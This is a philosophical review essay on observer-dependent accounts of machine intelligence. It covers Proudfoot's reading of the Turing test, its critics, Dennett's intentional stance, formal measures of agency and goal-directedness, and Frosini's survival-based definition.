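Most commentators have read Turing as a behaviourist, who thinks a machine is intelligent if it behaves intelligently. Proudfoot objects that the imitation game tests the judge's reaction rather than the machine's behaviour, because Turing asked whether the judge would decide wrongly as often as when the game is played with a man and a woman. A behaviourist could treat the judge's mistakes as indirect evidence of human-like behaviour, but she thinks this evidence would be poor, since the judge may be gullible or the programmer lucky. She also asks why a behaviourist would hide the machine, require it to deceive and give it a human rival, instead of just setting it some tasks. And if behaviour were enough, Turing would have had no reason to write in 1948 that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind as on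 the properties of the object.

The argument from the design of the game is not decisive. Suppose wine tasters can't tell a cheap bottle from an expensive one. Their failure is evidence about the wine, and it is better evidence if they tasted both wines side by side with the labels covered. A behaviourist can defend Turing's decision to hide the players in the same way.

Gullible judges are also a problem for Proudfoot. If average judges are easy to fool, a behaviourist can say that they passed a machine whose behaviour wasn't really human-like, but by Proudfoot's criterion that machine is intelligent. She answers that Turing's game protects against the most common kind of gullibility, the tendency to see minds in machines. A judge with this tendency will see a mind in both players, so over many rounds the tendency shouldn't favour either. Judges also fear the embarrassment of taking a machine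 for a person, which makes them suspicious.

Turing's remarks on free will give Proudfoot some independent support. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine, the Analytical Engine, had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing asked instead whether a machine can surprise us. He admitted that machines often surprised him only because he had calculated carelessly. But if a machine did something interesting that we had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that it had originated something, and he compared our pleasure to a teacher's when a pupil goes beyond the lesson. Proudfoot concludes that Turing treated free will as response-dependent too. On her reading, the normal subject is a teacher who doesn't know the machine's workings in detail, and the normal condition is the machine's education.

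The parallel with the imitation game is close, since in both cases Turing replaced a question about the machine with one about a person's reaction to it. But the parallel doesn't show that the reaction is part of free will. A teacher's surprise could simply be a sign that the machine has gone beyond its instructions, which would be true even if no teacher had seen it.

### Not just any beholder

In *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, Proudfoot (2014) argues that only a normal subject in normal conditions is qualified to judge whether a thing is intelligent, and that the thing's own properties count as well as the judge's reaction. She therefore denies that intelligence is in the eye of the beholder, a phrase Brooks used about his robots. She infers that intelligence is real even though the concept is response-dependent, meaning that our responses help to make a thing intelligent. This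 is compatible with her earlier claim that there is no observer-independent fact about intelligence, since money also depends on people's responses and is real.

In a later article, *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, Proudfoot (2022) distinguishes two meanings of "objective". In the first sense, a judgement is objective if it describes something that doesn't depend on anyone's mind, and she accepts that judgements of intelligence are subjective in this sense. In the second, a judgement is objective if it is free from personal bias, and she argues that Turing's game can produce such judgements. Under Lagunez's definition, a person who refuses on principle to call any machine intelligent is as good a judge as anyone else. In Turing's game, he can't apply that principle because he doesn't know which player is the machine.

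Much of the 2022 article replies to critics, whose objections differ in strength.

The philosopher Shlomo Danziger reads Turing as holding that a machine counts as intelligent once society sees it as intelligent. On this account, success in the game would eventually cause people to see machines that way, but doesn't itself make them intelligent. Proudfoot replies that Turing called it absurd to settle the question by an opinion poll. Turing had also noticed that when a machine manages something difficult, people tend to decide that the task never needed thought. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reacted this way in 1996, after the computer Deep Blue won a game against the chess champion Garry Kasparov. If Turing expected this reaction, he can hardly have designed the game to persuade people that machines are intelligent.

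This is a good answer, but it leaves open why the average judge, who is a member of the public, should have an opinion that counts in the game but not in a poll. Presumably the reason is that people answering a poll may never have interacted with the machine, while the judge has questioned it without knowing what it was.

In a 2020 doctoral thesis, Gonçalves made a more practical complaint. He argued that if the judge's reaction is what matters, the criterion doesn't help engineers build an intelligent machine, and they would do better to build one that deceives people, such as a "mechanical parrot" with a stock of ready-made replies. Proudfoot answers that engineers need to know when they have succeeded, even if the test doesn't show them how. They could also use a series of increasingly hard games, with a child as the human player at first and an adult later. This answers Gonçalves's first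 point, that the criterion doesn't help engineers.

Proudfoot replies to the worry about deception that there is no reason to expect a machine with canned remarks to do better than other machines. There is some evidence against this. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, recalls that the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of its judges in 2014. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges an excuse for its odd answers. It would have met Proudfoot's standard only if the man in the other game fooled judges no more often than that. Even so, its success suggests that a good disguise can make up for a lot of missing ability, so her reply doesn't remove the worry about deception.

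Peter Millican, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that Turing called intelligence an emotional concept to warn us against prejudice. Proudfoot replies that Turing used "emotional" in more than one sense. Turing dismissed some objections to thinking machines, such as religious ones, as "purely emotional", meaning irrational. But when he called the idea of intelligence "emotional rather than mathematical", she argues, he meant that it is response-dependent.

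But Turing made the two remarks in the same argument. As Wheeler points out, Turing said that the purely emotional objections don't need refuting, but that we can't wholly ignore them because the idea of intelligence is itself emotional. If "emotional" meant something different in each remark, it is hard to see why the response-dependence of the concept of intelligence should lend any weight to irrational objections. Millican's reading is therefore still possible.

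Proudfoot has a better answer to Millican's other suggestion, that Turing may have been careless. Millican quotes Turing's student Robin Gandy, who said that Turing intended the 1950 paper partly as propaganda. Proudfoot points out that propaganda wouldn't explain the 1948 remarks, which Turing wrote for the executive committee of a government laboratory.

### Red or water?

Wheeler agrees with Proudfoot that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent. But he distinguishes two models of response-dependence and thinks she attributes the wrong one to Turing.

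On what he calls the *transparency* model, having a property is nothing more than producing the right response in the right people. Many philosophers think of red in this way. On the *reference-fixing* model, people's responses only pick out which thing they are talking about, and its underlying nature determines what counts as that thing. Wheeler's example is water. People first identified it by how it looked, felt and tasted, and assumed that something underneath explained these appearances. This turned out to be H₂O. A liquid that seemed just like water but had a different chemistry wouldn't be water, as fool's gold isn't gold. And a small sample of H₂O that somehow didn't look or feel like water would still be water.

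On the transparency model, a computer that fools the average judge often enough is intelligent, and there is nothing left to discover. On the reference-fixing model, the judge provisionally counts the computer as intelligent, assuming it has the same underlying nature as other intelligent things. Wheeler takes that nature to be a certain pattern of computation. A brain and a silicon chip could share such a pattern, whereas they couldn't both be intelligent if intelligence were a particular kind of matter.

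Proudfoot thought it anachronistic to ask whether Turing's account was about the concept of intelligence or the property, because Turing's remarks suggest both. Wheeler replies that the same concept can't follow both models at once. He concludes that Proudfoot is committed to transparency, since she holds that facts about a machine's inner computation are no evidence of intelligence.

He has several reasons for preferring the other model. Turing gave the properties of the object as much weight as the judge's state of mind, and a machine's computation is one of its properties. Turing also seems to have believed that an expert who refuses to call any machine intelligent is making a mistake. If intelligence is only the average judge's response, the expert's mistake is just disagreeing with people who know less, but if intelligence has an underlying nature, the expert can be wrong about that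 nature.

Wheeler also sees a threat of circularity. We can explain red by sensations of red without circularity because the sensations aren't themselves red, but judging a conversation takes intelligence. He claims only that the reference-fixing model avoids this problem, not that the problem is fatal. Under that model, we could also withdraw our verdict if we opened up a successful machine and found that it worked in quite the wrong way, as a jeweller can after testing the metal.

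The last of these is the most persuasive, because most people would want to withdraw the verdict in some cases, such as Moor's example of a machine that a hidden person works by remote control. The words "in the actual world" don't exclude this case, since people could build such a machine. Proudfoot would have to say that the person, not the machine, was playing the game, and somebody would have to look inside to find this out.

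As an interpretation of Turing, Wheeler's proposal is less convincing. It requires somebody to examine how the machine works eventually. Newman took the 1952 rules to forbid this, and Turing didn't correct him. Experts would be best at this examination, so on Wheeler's reading it is odd that Turing excluded them. And if thinking were a pattern of computation, seeing the right pattern in a brain should make us more willing to say that the brain thinks, but Turing expected it to make us less willing.

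The comparison with water is also difficult because people and successful machines may have no interesting pattern of computation in common, whereas chemists found that nearly all samples of water were the same stuff. We would then have to decide whether the machines only resemble intelligent things, as fool's gold resembles gold, or whether intelligence comes in several kinds. The judge's response wouldn't help us decide. If the underlying nature determines whether something is intelligent, the judge's verdict on a particular machine is only evidence. The judge's response is still constitutive in one respect, because it settles what we use the word "intelligence" to talk about.

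In 2022, Proudfoot mentions Wheeler's objection in a note but leaves her reply for a later paper. Her main text confirms his account of her position by repeating that no property of a machine or a brain, including its computational structure, is enough for thinking unless someone responds to it. A defender could say that Wheeler's phrase "nothing more to" intelligence overstates her criterion, which gives one way of being intelligent and allows others. But this doesn't solve the problem of withdrawn verdicts, because if passing is enough to make a machine intelligent, a later discovery about its workings can't change that.

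### Who is the average judge?

Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that Proudfoot's "average interrogator" is mainly a statistic, although the term seems to describe an ordinary person who knows little about computers. Turing wrote in 1950 that one could use a number of interrogators and compile statistics of their answers, and in 1952 he replaced the single judge with a jury. On this reading, pooling many people's verdicts produces the average judge. Kabbach accepts that each of these people may also be average in the usual sense of not being an expert.

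He thinks that individual judges look for *normal* human behaviour, and that what seems normal to them depends on their own lives. When users of a programmers' website discussed what to ask in a Turing test, one suggested mentioning September 11th, because a human would get the reference. Another replied that most of the world's population wouldn't. Pooling judgements is supposed to cancel out such personal assumptions.

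Suppose each panel has five judges, and each judge plays 20 rounds against the same machine. Suppose also that judges are wrong 40 per cent of the time in the game between the man and the woman. The machine then has to fool them in at least 8 rounds out of 20.

| Rounds in which the machine fooled the judge | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
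| First panel | 4 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 45 of 100 |
| Second panel | 11 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 46 of 100 |

Three of the ten judges, taken alone, would fail the machine. One judge was wrong about it in a fifth of her rounds and another in more than two thirds. Yet both panels of five pass it, with almost the same score. Such close agreement is partly luck. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, panel averages will have a standard deviation of about 9 points for panels of five and only 2 points for panels of a hundred.

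The pool gives Proudfoot's criterion a definite judge and explains how a verdict can depend on people's responses without depending on any particular person's. We can also say that a single judge was wrong about the machine, because we can compare her verdict with the pool's average.

But pooling removes the differences between judges and leaves the assumptions they share. Suppose both panels came from one country, and judges in a second country are fooled in only 20 of 100 rounds because the machine keeps getting local school life and jokes wrong. More judges from each country would make the two figures more precise, but the gap between them would remain. If half the judges came from each country, the machine would fool them about a third of the time and fail. Somebody has to choose the mix of judges, and Turing didn't say how.

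Kabbach expects that in practice the pool of judges would reflect one culture. Psychologists have drawn most of their subjects from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and a careless choice of judges would make WEIRD behaviour the standard of normal intelligence. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet, who introduced the statistical idea of an average person in the nineteenth century, meant the average of a particular people or nation, not of everyone.

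The judges also have to share a culture with the players. Kabbach imagines judges who know no English and players who write only in English. The judges can only guess, so they are wrong half the time, and any machine passes, whatever it types. Less extreme misunderstandings may affect an ordinary game without anyone noticing. Letting the judge bring up any subject makes the game hard for a machine, but it also makes it impossible to guarantee that judges and players have enough in common. This is an objection to the word "unrestricted" in Proudfoot's criterion as much as to "average".

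Averaging has a deeper problem. Quetelet took his method from astronomers, who averaged their measurements of a star's position because each contained some error. The star had a position before anybody measured it. If intelligence is response-dependent, judges have no such independent fact to measure, so we can't say that their pooled verdict is closer to the truth than a single judge's. We can only decide to use it as the standard. Kabbach himself asks whether we discover the normal behaviour that emerges from the test or construct it as a fiction. The human players make this harder to answer because they behave as they think the judges expect, rather than as they normally would. In an early contest, judges took a woman for a computer because she knew too much about Shakespeare, and two researchers who ran later contests advised human players not to seem too knowledgeable.

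Kabbach concluded that language models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, because their makers want them to be exceptionally good, while normal human mistakes help a player pass. He expected that a model might pass for a while, after it stopped being too bad to seem human and before it became too good. He also accepted that developers could train a model to make normal mistakes, but thought it would be difficult to find out what those are. Language models have since passed versions of the game, in results published in 2026, so his expectation looks too pessimistic, though his distinction between normal and exceptional behaviour may still be sound. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that people disagree about whether such models have passed and whether a model that passes is intelligent.

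Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, adapt Proudfoot's criterion to the question of whether a program understands language, and replace the imitation game with a test of a particular skill. The program understands language in that respect if and only if an average observer, having seen its results, thinks the probability that it does is above a threshold. In practice, the people with an interest in the program, or experts who represent them, have to agree on how to interpret the results.

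This is more useful to engineers than an unrestricted conversation, and "only if" means that a program can now fail. But a committee has replaced the average observer, and it may include the experts Turing kept out. The threshold also allows a program to go from not understanding language to understanding it without changing. If the threshold is 90 per cent and the observer is 88 per cent sure, one more good result that raises her confidence to 91 per cent is enough. Sugawara and Tsugita describe test results as inductive evidence, which fits an evidential view better. On that view, the program understood all along and the observer has just become confident enough to say so.

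### A judge who doesn't know there is a test

Markus Pantsar, a philosopher at RWTH Aachen University, changes both the judge and the conditions. He sees no reason to connect intelligence with the ability to pass for something one is not. Some birds pretend to be injured to lead predators away from the nest, and biologists usually regard this as instinct, while a machine might be highly intelligent and a hopeless impostor. Pantsar therefore proposes a community-based intelligence test, which has three stages:

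1. An AI system joins an existing online community in the way that a new human member would.
2. It communicates with the other members for a long time, and they don't know that a test is taking place.
3. The organisers tell the members about the test and find out whether they had recognised the system as a computer.

Pantsar's main example is a community of mathematicians. The system would write papers, send them to colleagues and discuss them, perhaps for a couple of years. If nobody had detected it by then, it would pass. Pantsar would count this as a sign of mathematical intelligence, not of intelligence in general, because he thinks the experts in each field are the best judges of intelligence in it. Turing excluded experts on machines from judging, but not experts on the topic of conversation.

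The test still involves some deception. The organisers have to hide what the system is, and may give it a name, an email address and even a university affiliation. Pantsar wants to avoid a system whose developers have designed its answers to deceive. The mathematical system would be designed to produce good mathematics, which is its colleagues' aim too, and wouldn't need to make spelling mistakes or invent a childhood. If someone asked it whether it was a computer, it would say yes. Pantsar doesn't see this as a problem, because a member who asks already suspects the answer, and the system has then failed.

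The last stage depends on how the system joined. If it joined with new human members, the organisers can ask which of the newcomers was the computer. If it joined alone, they can't simply ask whether it was human, because that question makes people suspicious of everybody. Pantsar suggests asking members to rate one another's intelligence instead, and passing the system if they rate it no lower than the rest. This question is close to the one Lagunez's observer answers, because members judge how intelligent someone seemed rather than whether they were human. They also answer from long acquaintance instead of five minutes of typing.

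Pantsar argues that judges who don't know about the test have no reason to suspect everyone of being a machine, as contest judges did. But they also have no reason to check. A system might last two years because it was clever, or because its colleagues were too busy to read its papers and just sent polite replies. Pantsar expects communities to remove incompetent members in their own interest. This is plausible for mathematicians, who must rely on one another's proofs, but less so for a large, casual forum.

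The detection version of the test can also err in the opposite direction, by failing a system for being too good at mathematics. Pantsar says that nothing prevents the system from outperforming the human members, but a newcomer who proved an important theorem every day would soon arouse suspicion and then fail. The same newcomer would do very well in the version that uses ratings.

Pantsar had no plans to carry out the test when he proposed it. He thought researchers would first have to consider whether it is ethical to give a machine a false human identity, and what harm it might do to a community that had come to trust it.

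## The view that a judgement is right when it predicts

Proudfoot and Pantsar each decide in advance who is fit to judge, whereas the American philosopher Daniel Dennett let anyone judge and then checked the judgement against what the system does next. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) wrote about beliefs and desires rather than intelligence. He argued that whether something has a belief is an objective matter, but that an observer can find out only by using a certain strategy to predict its behaviour and seeing how well the strategy works.

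### The intentional stance

Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a thing will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* finds out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a simple way when he predicts the effect of leaving a pot on the burner. An observer who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. He works out what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to learn, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. He starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the standard where necessary.

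People use this strategy with one another all the time. It also works on a chess program, which may have many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth making. It even works on a clam, which keeps its shell shut while it "believes" there is danger nearby. Dennett concluded that any system is a believer if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. A thermostat qualifies in a very small way, and he thought that people differ from it only in degree, though the difference is enormous.

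This view seems to let us attribute beliefs to anything. Dennett gave the example of the lectern in his lecture room. If we say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we predict that it will stay put, and it does. He excluded the lectern because the observer already knew that it would do nothing and chose the beliefs to fit, so the stance added no predictive power. This is a better answer to the rock that "knows" how to fall than Gershenson's appeal to complexity, because it explains what is wrong with describing the rock that way.

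### How a judge can be wrong

An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but he can't decide whether it works. Suppose a man fires a gun and an observer insists that the man believed it was unloaded. The observer may have to add that the man took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then explain why he would think so. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) treated the need for more and more excuses like these as grounds for rejecting an interpretation. He also compared the stance with astrology. Astrologers see elaborate patterns in people's lives, and people have got rich by selling those patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

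If a judgement is right when it predicts what a system will do, every judge could be wrong about a system that kept doing what none of them expected. On Proudfoot's view, by contrast, the average judge can't be wrong about a machine that passes Turing's test. For Dennett, a judge's verdict is only evidence, although what it is evidence of is how well a judge would predict the system by taking the intentional stance.

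Dennett still allowed verdicts to vary somewhat with the judge. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently but predict her behaviour about equally well over the years. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown was right about something important, but Jones can count his mistake among the errors he allowed for, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett held that if neither can improve his scheme by studying the other's successes, no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella believed. That is hard to accept when the disagreement is about suicide, but it concedes much less than Gershenson does, since both interpretations have to predict well before either counts.

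### An agent or a device?

Dennett gave no formula for when the stance predicts well enough. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supplied one for an artificial judge that sees only a system's inputs and actions. The judge compares two kinds of explanation. A *device* responds to its inputs by a rule, with occasional errors. An *agent* does whatever best achieves a goal, also with errors. The judge gives the two kinds equal chances at first, and then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

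P(agent | path) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability that an agent would have taken the observed path, averaged over the goals the judge considers, and D is the probability that a device would have taken it, averaged over possible rules.

The following example is invented, but it uses their formulas. A system starts facing right on an open grid and moves one square at a time. A red balloon is seven squares to the right and three squares up, and three other balloons are further up and to the left of the starting square. The system goes three squares right, three up and four right, reaching the red balloon in ten steps, the fewest possible.

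Under the device model, each move depends on the last move and on what is in the square ahead. The probability of a move is (n + 1)/(N + 4), where N is the number of times that situation has come up and n is the number of times the system has made that move in it. Under the agent model for the red balloon, the probability of a move that brings the system closer to the balloon is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one such move, 3/4 after two, and so on. If two moves are equally good, they share this probability.

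| Step | Square ahead, last move | Move | Probability if it seeks the red balloon | Probability if it is a device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty, right | right | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | empty, right | right | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 3 | empty, right | right | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 4 | empty, right | up | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 5 | empty, up | up | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 6 | empty, up | up | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 7 | empty, up | right | 0.88 | 0.17 |
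| 8 | empty, right | right | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 9 | empty, right | right | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 10 | red, right | right | 0.91 | 0.25 |

Multiplying down the columns gives 1/704 for a seeker of the red balloon and 1/120,960 for a device. The device model predicts the two turns poorly, because nothing in front of the system accounts for them, and also the last step, where the situation is new. Seeking any of the other three balloons explains the path far worse than seeking the red one, so A is slightly more than a quarter of 1/704, or about 0.000356. D is about 0.0000083. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore about 0.98.

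Orseau and colleagues tried their judge on several paths in a small maze with four balloons. It classed a system that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, and also one that followed the walls. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the wall-follower's moves better than a goal of avoiding walls does. The judge classed a system that went straight to a balloon as an agent. Neither the device model nor the agent model fitted a hundred random moves well, and the judge put the probability of a device at 0.92.

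A system that only reacts can still count as an agent. One part of the Go program AlphaGo picks a move directly from the board position, without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would require listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. The opposite is true of a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, while Newton's laws do.

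### What the judge still has to choose

The arithmetic is the same for everyone, but judges can disagree about which inputs to use. The table shows how three such choices affect the verdict on the ten-step path.

| The judge's choices | A | D | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances, all four balloons | 0.000356 | 0.0000083 | 0.98 |
| Only a 1 per cent chance of an agent at the start | 0.000356 | 0.0000083 | 0.30 |
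| Red balloon left off the list of goals | 0.0000007 | 0.0000083 | 0.08 |
| Someone steers the system from outside | 0.000356 | 0.000417 | 0.46 |

The second row changes the *prior*, the probability before any evidence. A judge who has seen a hundred clockwork toys and one mouse might reasonably start with that prior. Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability and suggest that a prior could reflect the observer's background knowledge and computing power. More evidence usually reduces the prior's effect, but ten steps are not much evidence.

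In the third row, the judge hasn't thought of the right goal and so concludes that the system is probably a device. Something similar happened in the maze, where one system headed for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. A judge who assumed a single goal throughout found the device model better, but a judge who allowed for changes of goal found overwhelming evidence of an agent.

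A list of goals can also be too broad. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that any deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs. For example, the system might believe that it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope of success. They present this as a challenge to tests like the one in *Agents and Devices*, because acting optimally for some goal doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. A judge can meet the challenge by giving long, tailored goals a very low prior, much as Dennett penalised the lectern's beliefs. But the verdict then depends on the language in which the judge measures length, and McGregor and colleagues say that their own framework can't yet rank one attribution above another. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical dynamics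 are consistent with its having beliefs and acting on them optimally, without comparing predictions.

The last row concerns the boundary of the system, which Orseau and colleagues take as given. Suppose a child steers a toy car by remote control. The first calculation counts the child as part of the system. If the judge draws the boundary around the car alone, the child's commands become its inputs, and a model of the car as a device that learns to obey them predicts the moves slightly better than the agent model does. The same ten moves then leave the judge undecided.

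Abel and colleagues argue that no refinement will remove such choices. The four choices in their reference frame correspond to four marks of agency, which they adapted from work by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and others.

*Individuality* means that a boundary separates the system from its surroundings. With a learning program built from a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network or around its last few layers, and this choice can change which policy counts as best.

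The second mark is being the *source of action*. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. An observer needs a causal model to say where an action starts, and in some cases the model shows an agent under one reasonable choice of variables but not under another.

A system has *normativity* when goals or norms regulate what it does. The broken thermostat and the rolling rock show why an observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

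The fourth mark, *adaptivity*, means that the system adjusts its actions to its inputs to pursue its goals. If a program always gives the same response to the same input, an observer can call it adaptive because its output varies with its input, or not adaptive because its rule never changes.

The argument shows that a verdict requires these choices, but not that all choices are equally good. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's stance could become a rule for choosing frames, by preferring those that predict or explain best. In the toy car example, this rule gives each judge a good reason for his frame, but the reason depends on what he can observe. A judge who can hear the child's commands predicts the car best by treating it as a device, while one who can't hear them does better to treat the car and child together as an agent.

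Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure of goal-directedness can't be called objective, because it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and the run fits all three. Dennett could agree that the measure shows only fit and still call it objective, because anyone can check how well a given model fits.

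### Is a useful description a true one?

Sailors can navigate well by assuming that the sun goes round the earth, but predictive success doesn't make that assumption true. One might say the same of beliefs and goals. The philosopher Peter Smith raised a version of this objection after Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Smith noted that we can calculate the pull between the earth and the moon as if each were a single point, although strictly neither is. The philosopher Fred Dretske made the opposite objection, that centres of gravity are perfectly real.

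Dennett replied in *Real Patterns* with a test for when a pattern is real. His example is a frame of 900 dots in which ten black dots and ten white dots alternate along each row, with a few mistakes. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer. As the mistakes multiply, the list grows until the rule no longer shortens the message and no pattern is left. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list of dots, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. He held that talk of beliefs and desires describes a pattern of this kind in behaviour. Such talk also picks out causes. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the sign's meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does.

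This view answers the charge that beliefs are merely convenient fictions, but it sets a low standard. It excludes only pure randomness, and Dennett accepted that one set of data can contain several real patterns. One observer may use a simple rule with many exceptions and another a complicated rule with few, and both can make money by betting on their predictions.

The case of the sailors is harder, because the sun's apparent path across the sky is a real pattern by Dennett's test, yet the sailors are wrong about what produces it. Dennett would say that the intentional stance describes a pattern in behaviour and makes no claim about the mechanism behind it. That reply works for anyone who uses "intelligent" to describe how a thing behaves, but it won't satisfy someone who uses the word for whatever produces the behaviour.

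### The physicist who doesn't need the stance

The philosopher Robert Nozick put a different objection to Dennett. He imagined Martians who know physics so well that they can predict everything we do from the motions of our particles. They don't need to think of us as having beliefs, just as an engineer doesn't need to think of a thermostat that way. It seems to follow that we are believers only to observers as limited as we are.

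Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing a pattern that is really there. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he phoned in an order for 500 General Motors shares, without seeing that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

He then imagined a contest in which a Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking whether her caller is bringing the boss to dinner and telling him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating every turn of the journey, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

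The contest shows that the intentional stance takes little computation, but the Martian still predicts correctly without it. Dennett conceded in 1991 that physical predictions override intentional ones when the two conflict, though they usually require an unmanageable amount of computation. If being a believer meant being easier for a particular judge to predict using the stance, we would be believers for one another but not for the Martians, which Dennett thought intolerable. He therefore has to rely on the pattern, which is there for the Martians too, rather than on the computation the stance saves.

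His best illustration is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell on a grid is on or off, and one simple rule about its neighbours determines its next state. Anyone who applies the rule can predict every cell perfectly. But trillions of cells can be arranged to work as a computer playing chess against itself. An observer who recognises the game can predict what happens next by looking for a good move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. This observer knows all the physics and can see every cell, so the chess player can't appear because of ignorance.

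*Agents and Devices* contains a mathematical version of the Martians. Orseau and colleagues considered an ideal judge that weighs every computable rule, favours short ones and ignores how long they take to run. One short rule is a program that takes any goal and works out the best action. The judge can use this program to redescribe any agent as a device with a fixed extra penalty for length, so the device explanation never scores much worse than the agent explanation. They suggest penalising device rules for computing time. But then everything may start to look like an agent, because the agent model isn't penalised for the time it spends planning, so they propose penalising goals more heavily to compensate. Whether the ideal judge finds agents therefore depends partly on the penalty for computation, which somebody has to choose.

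### Seeking a goal and seeking it well

A system can seek a goal without doing so intelligently. The intentional stance predicts a clam's behaviour very well, but few people would call a clam clever. In the maze experiments, one system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The judge's evidence favoured the view that this system was an agent by nearly 100,000 to one, compared with about 900 to one for the system that went straight to its balloon. A long detour can provide more evidence of a goal than a short, efficient trip because the judge sees more moves.

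MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make the separation explicit in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. They measure how much better an observer predicts the mouse by assuming that its behaviour depends on a goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its failure is just as unlikely to be accidental. They mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

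The ten-step path can produce the same odd result. Suppose the other three balloons lay below and to the left of the starting square, and the judge left the red one off the list. Every move would then take the system further from all the goals considered, yet the probability of an agent would still be 0.91, because the formula allows for agents that always choose badly.

Rajcic and Søgaard describe an attempt by Tom Everitt and others to separate ability from willingness. The experimenters measure what a system can do in controlled conditions, calculate the best result it could achieve with those abilities, and compare this with what it does. A weak system that does all it can would count as more strongly goal-directed than a brilliant one that falls far short of its best. To call either system intelligent, a judge needs a standard for how well it must pursue a goal, and successfully predicting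 its behaviour doesn't supply one.

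## Tests that name their judge: formal generalisations

In *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008), Patrizio Frosini, a mathematician at the University of Bologna, defined intelligence by how long a system lasts, perhaps the simplest measure of how well it does. He wanted definitions exact enough to prove something about them, and he included the observer in each one, so a different observer can give a different score. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) have since done the same for Turing's game in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, where any interactive program can be the judge, the imitator or the thing imitated.

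### An observer with a short list

Frosini's world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells governed by a fixed rule, as in Conway's Game of Life. At every step an observer looks at the grid and reports the state of the entity it is watching for and the state of that entity's environment, choosing each from a finite list. The entity's list includes 0, which means "not there". Frosini doesn't specify how the observer arrives at its reports, and nobody else can overrule them.

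An *entity* is then an unbroken run of steps at which the observer reports something other than 0. Those steps are its lifetime, and the reports on the surroundings over the same steps are its *environment*. Its intelligence is the length of its life, less one:

intelligence = (number of steps in the lifetime) − 1

In Frosini's small example, a glider, which is a pattern in the Game of Life, moves diagonally across the grid until it hits a stationary block. The observer finds the glider at each of the first fifteen steps and never again, so the glider's intelligence is 14.

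This observer judges only when a thing is present, not whether it is intelligent, and anyone can count the steps it survives. Gershenson had offered survival as his own criterion and let others choose theirs, whereas Frosini made it the definition of intelligence. But Frosini used "survival" broadly, to include remaining in a game or contest. For a chess player, the threats are her opponent's moves, and a contestant in a puzzle competition survives one step for each puzzle she solves.

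A sequoia outlives any man, but few people think it is more intelligent. Frosini replied that a forest is the wrong world for comparing them. The dangers should be things that people regard as problems. If the two competed directly for survival, the man could easily destroy the tree.

His other example is a pendulum that never stops swinging. An observer who only records its movements will see it live indefinitely, and so will judge it enormously intelligent. Frosini answered that a human observer can also imagine stopping or smashing the pendulum, and that the imagined pendulum does nothing to save itself. The right world for the test is therefore her brain, where the pendulum does not survive for long. An observer that works like a camera would disagree, but Frosini did not find it surprising that an unusual observer would have an unusual concept of intelligence.

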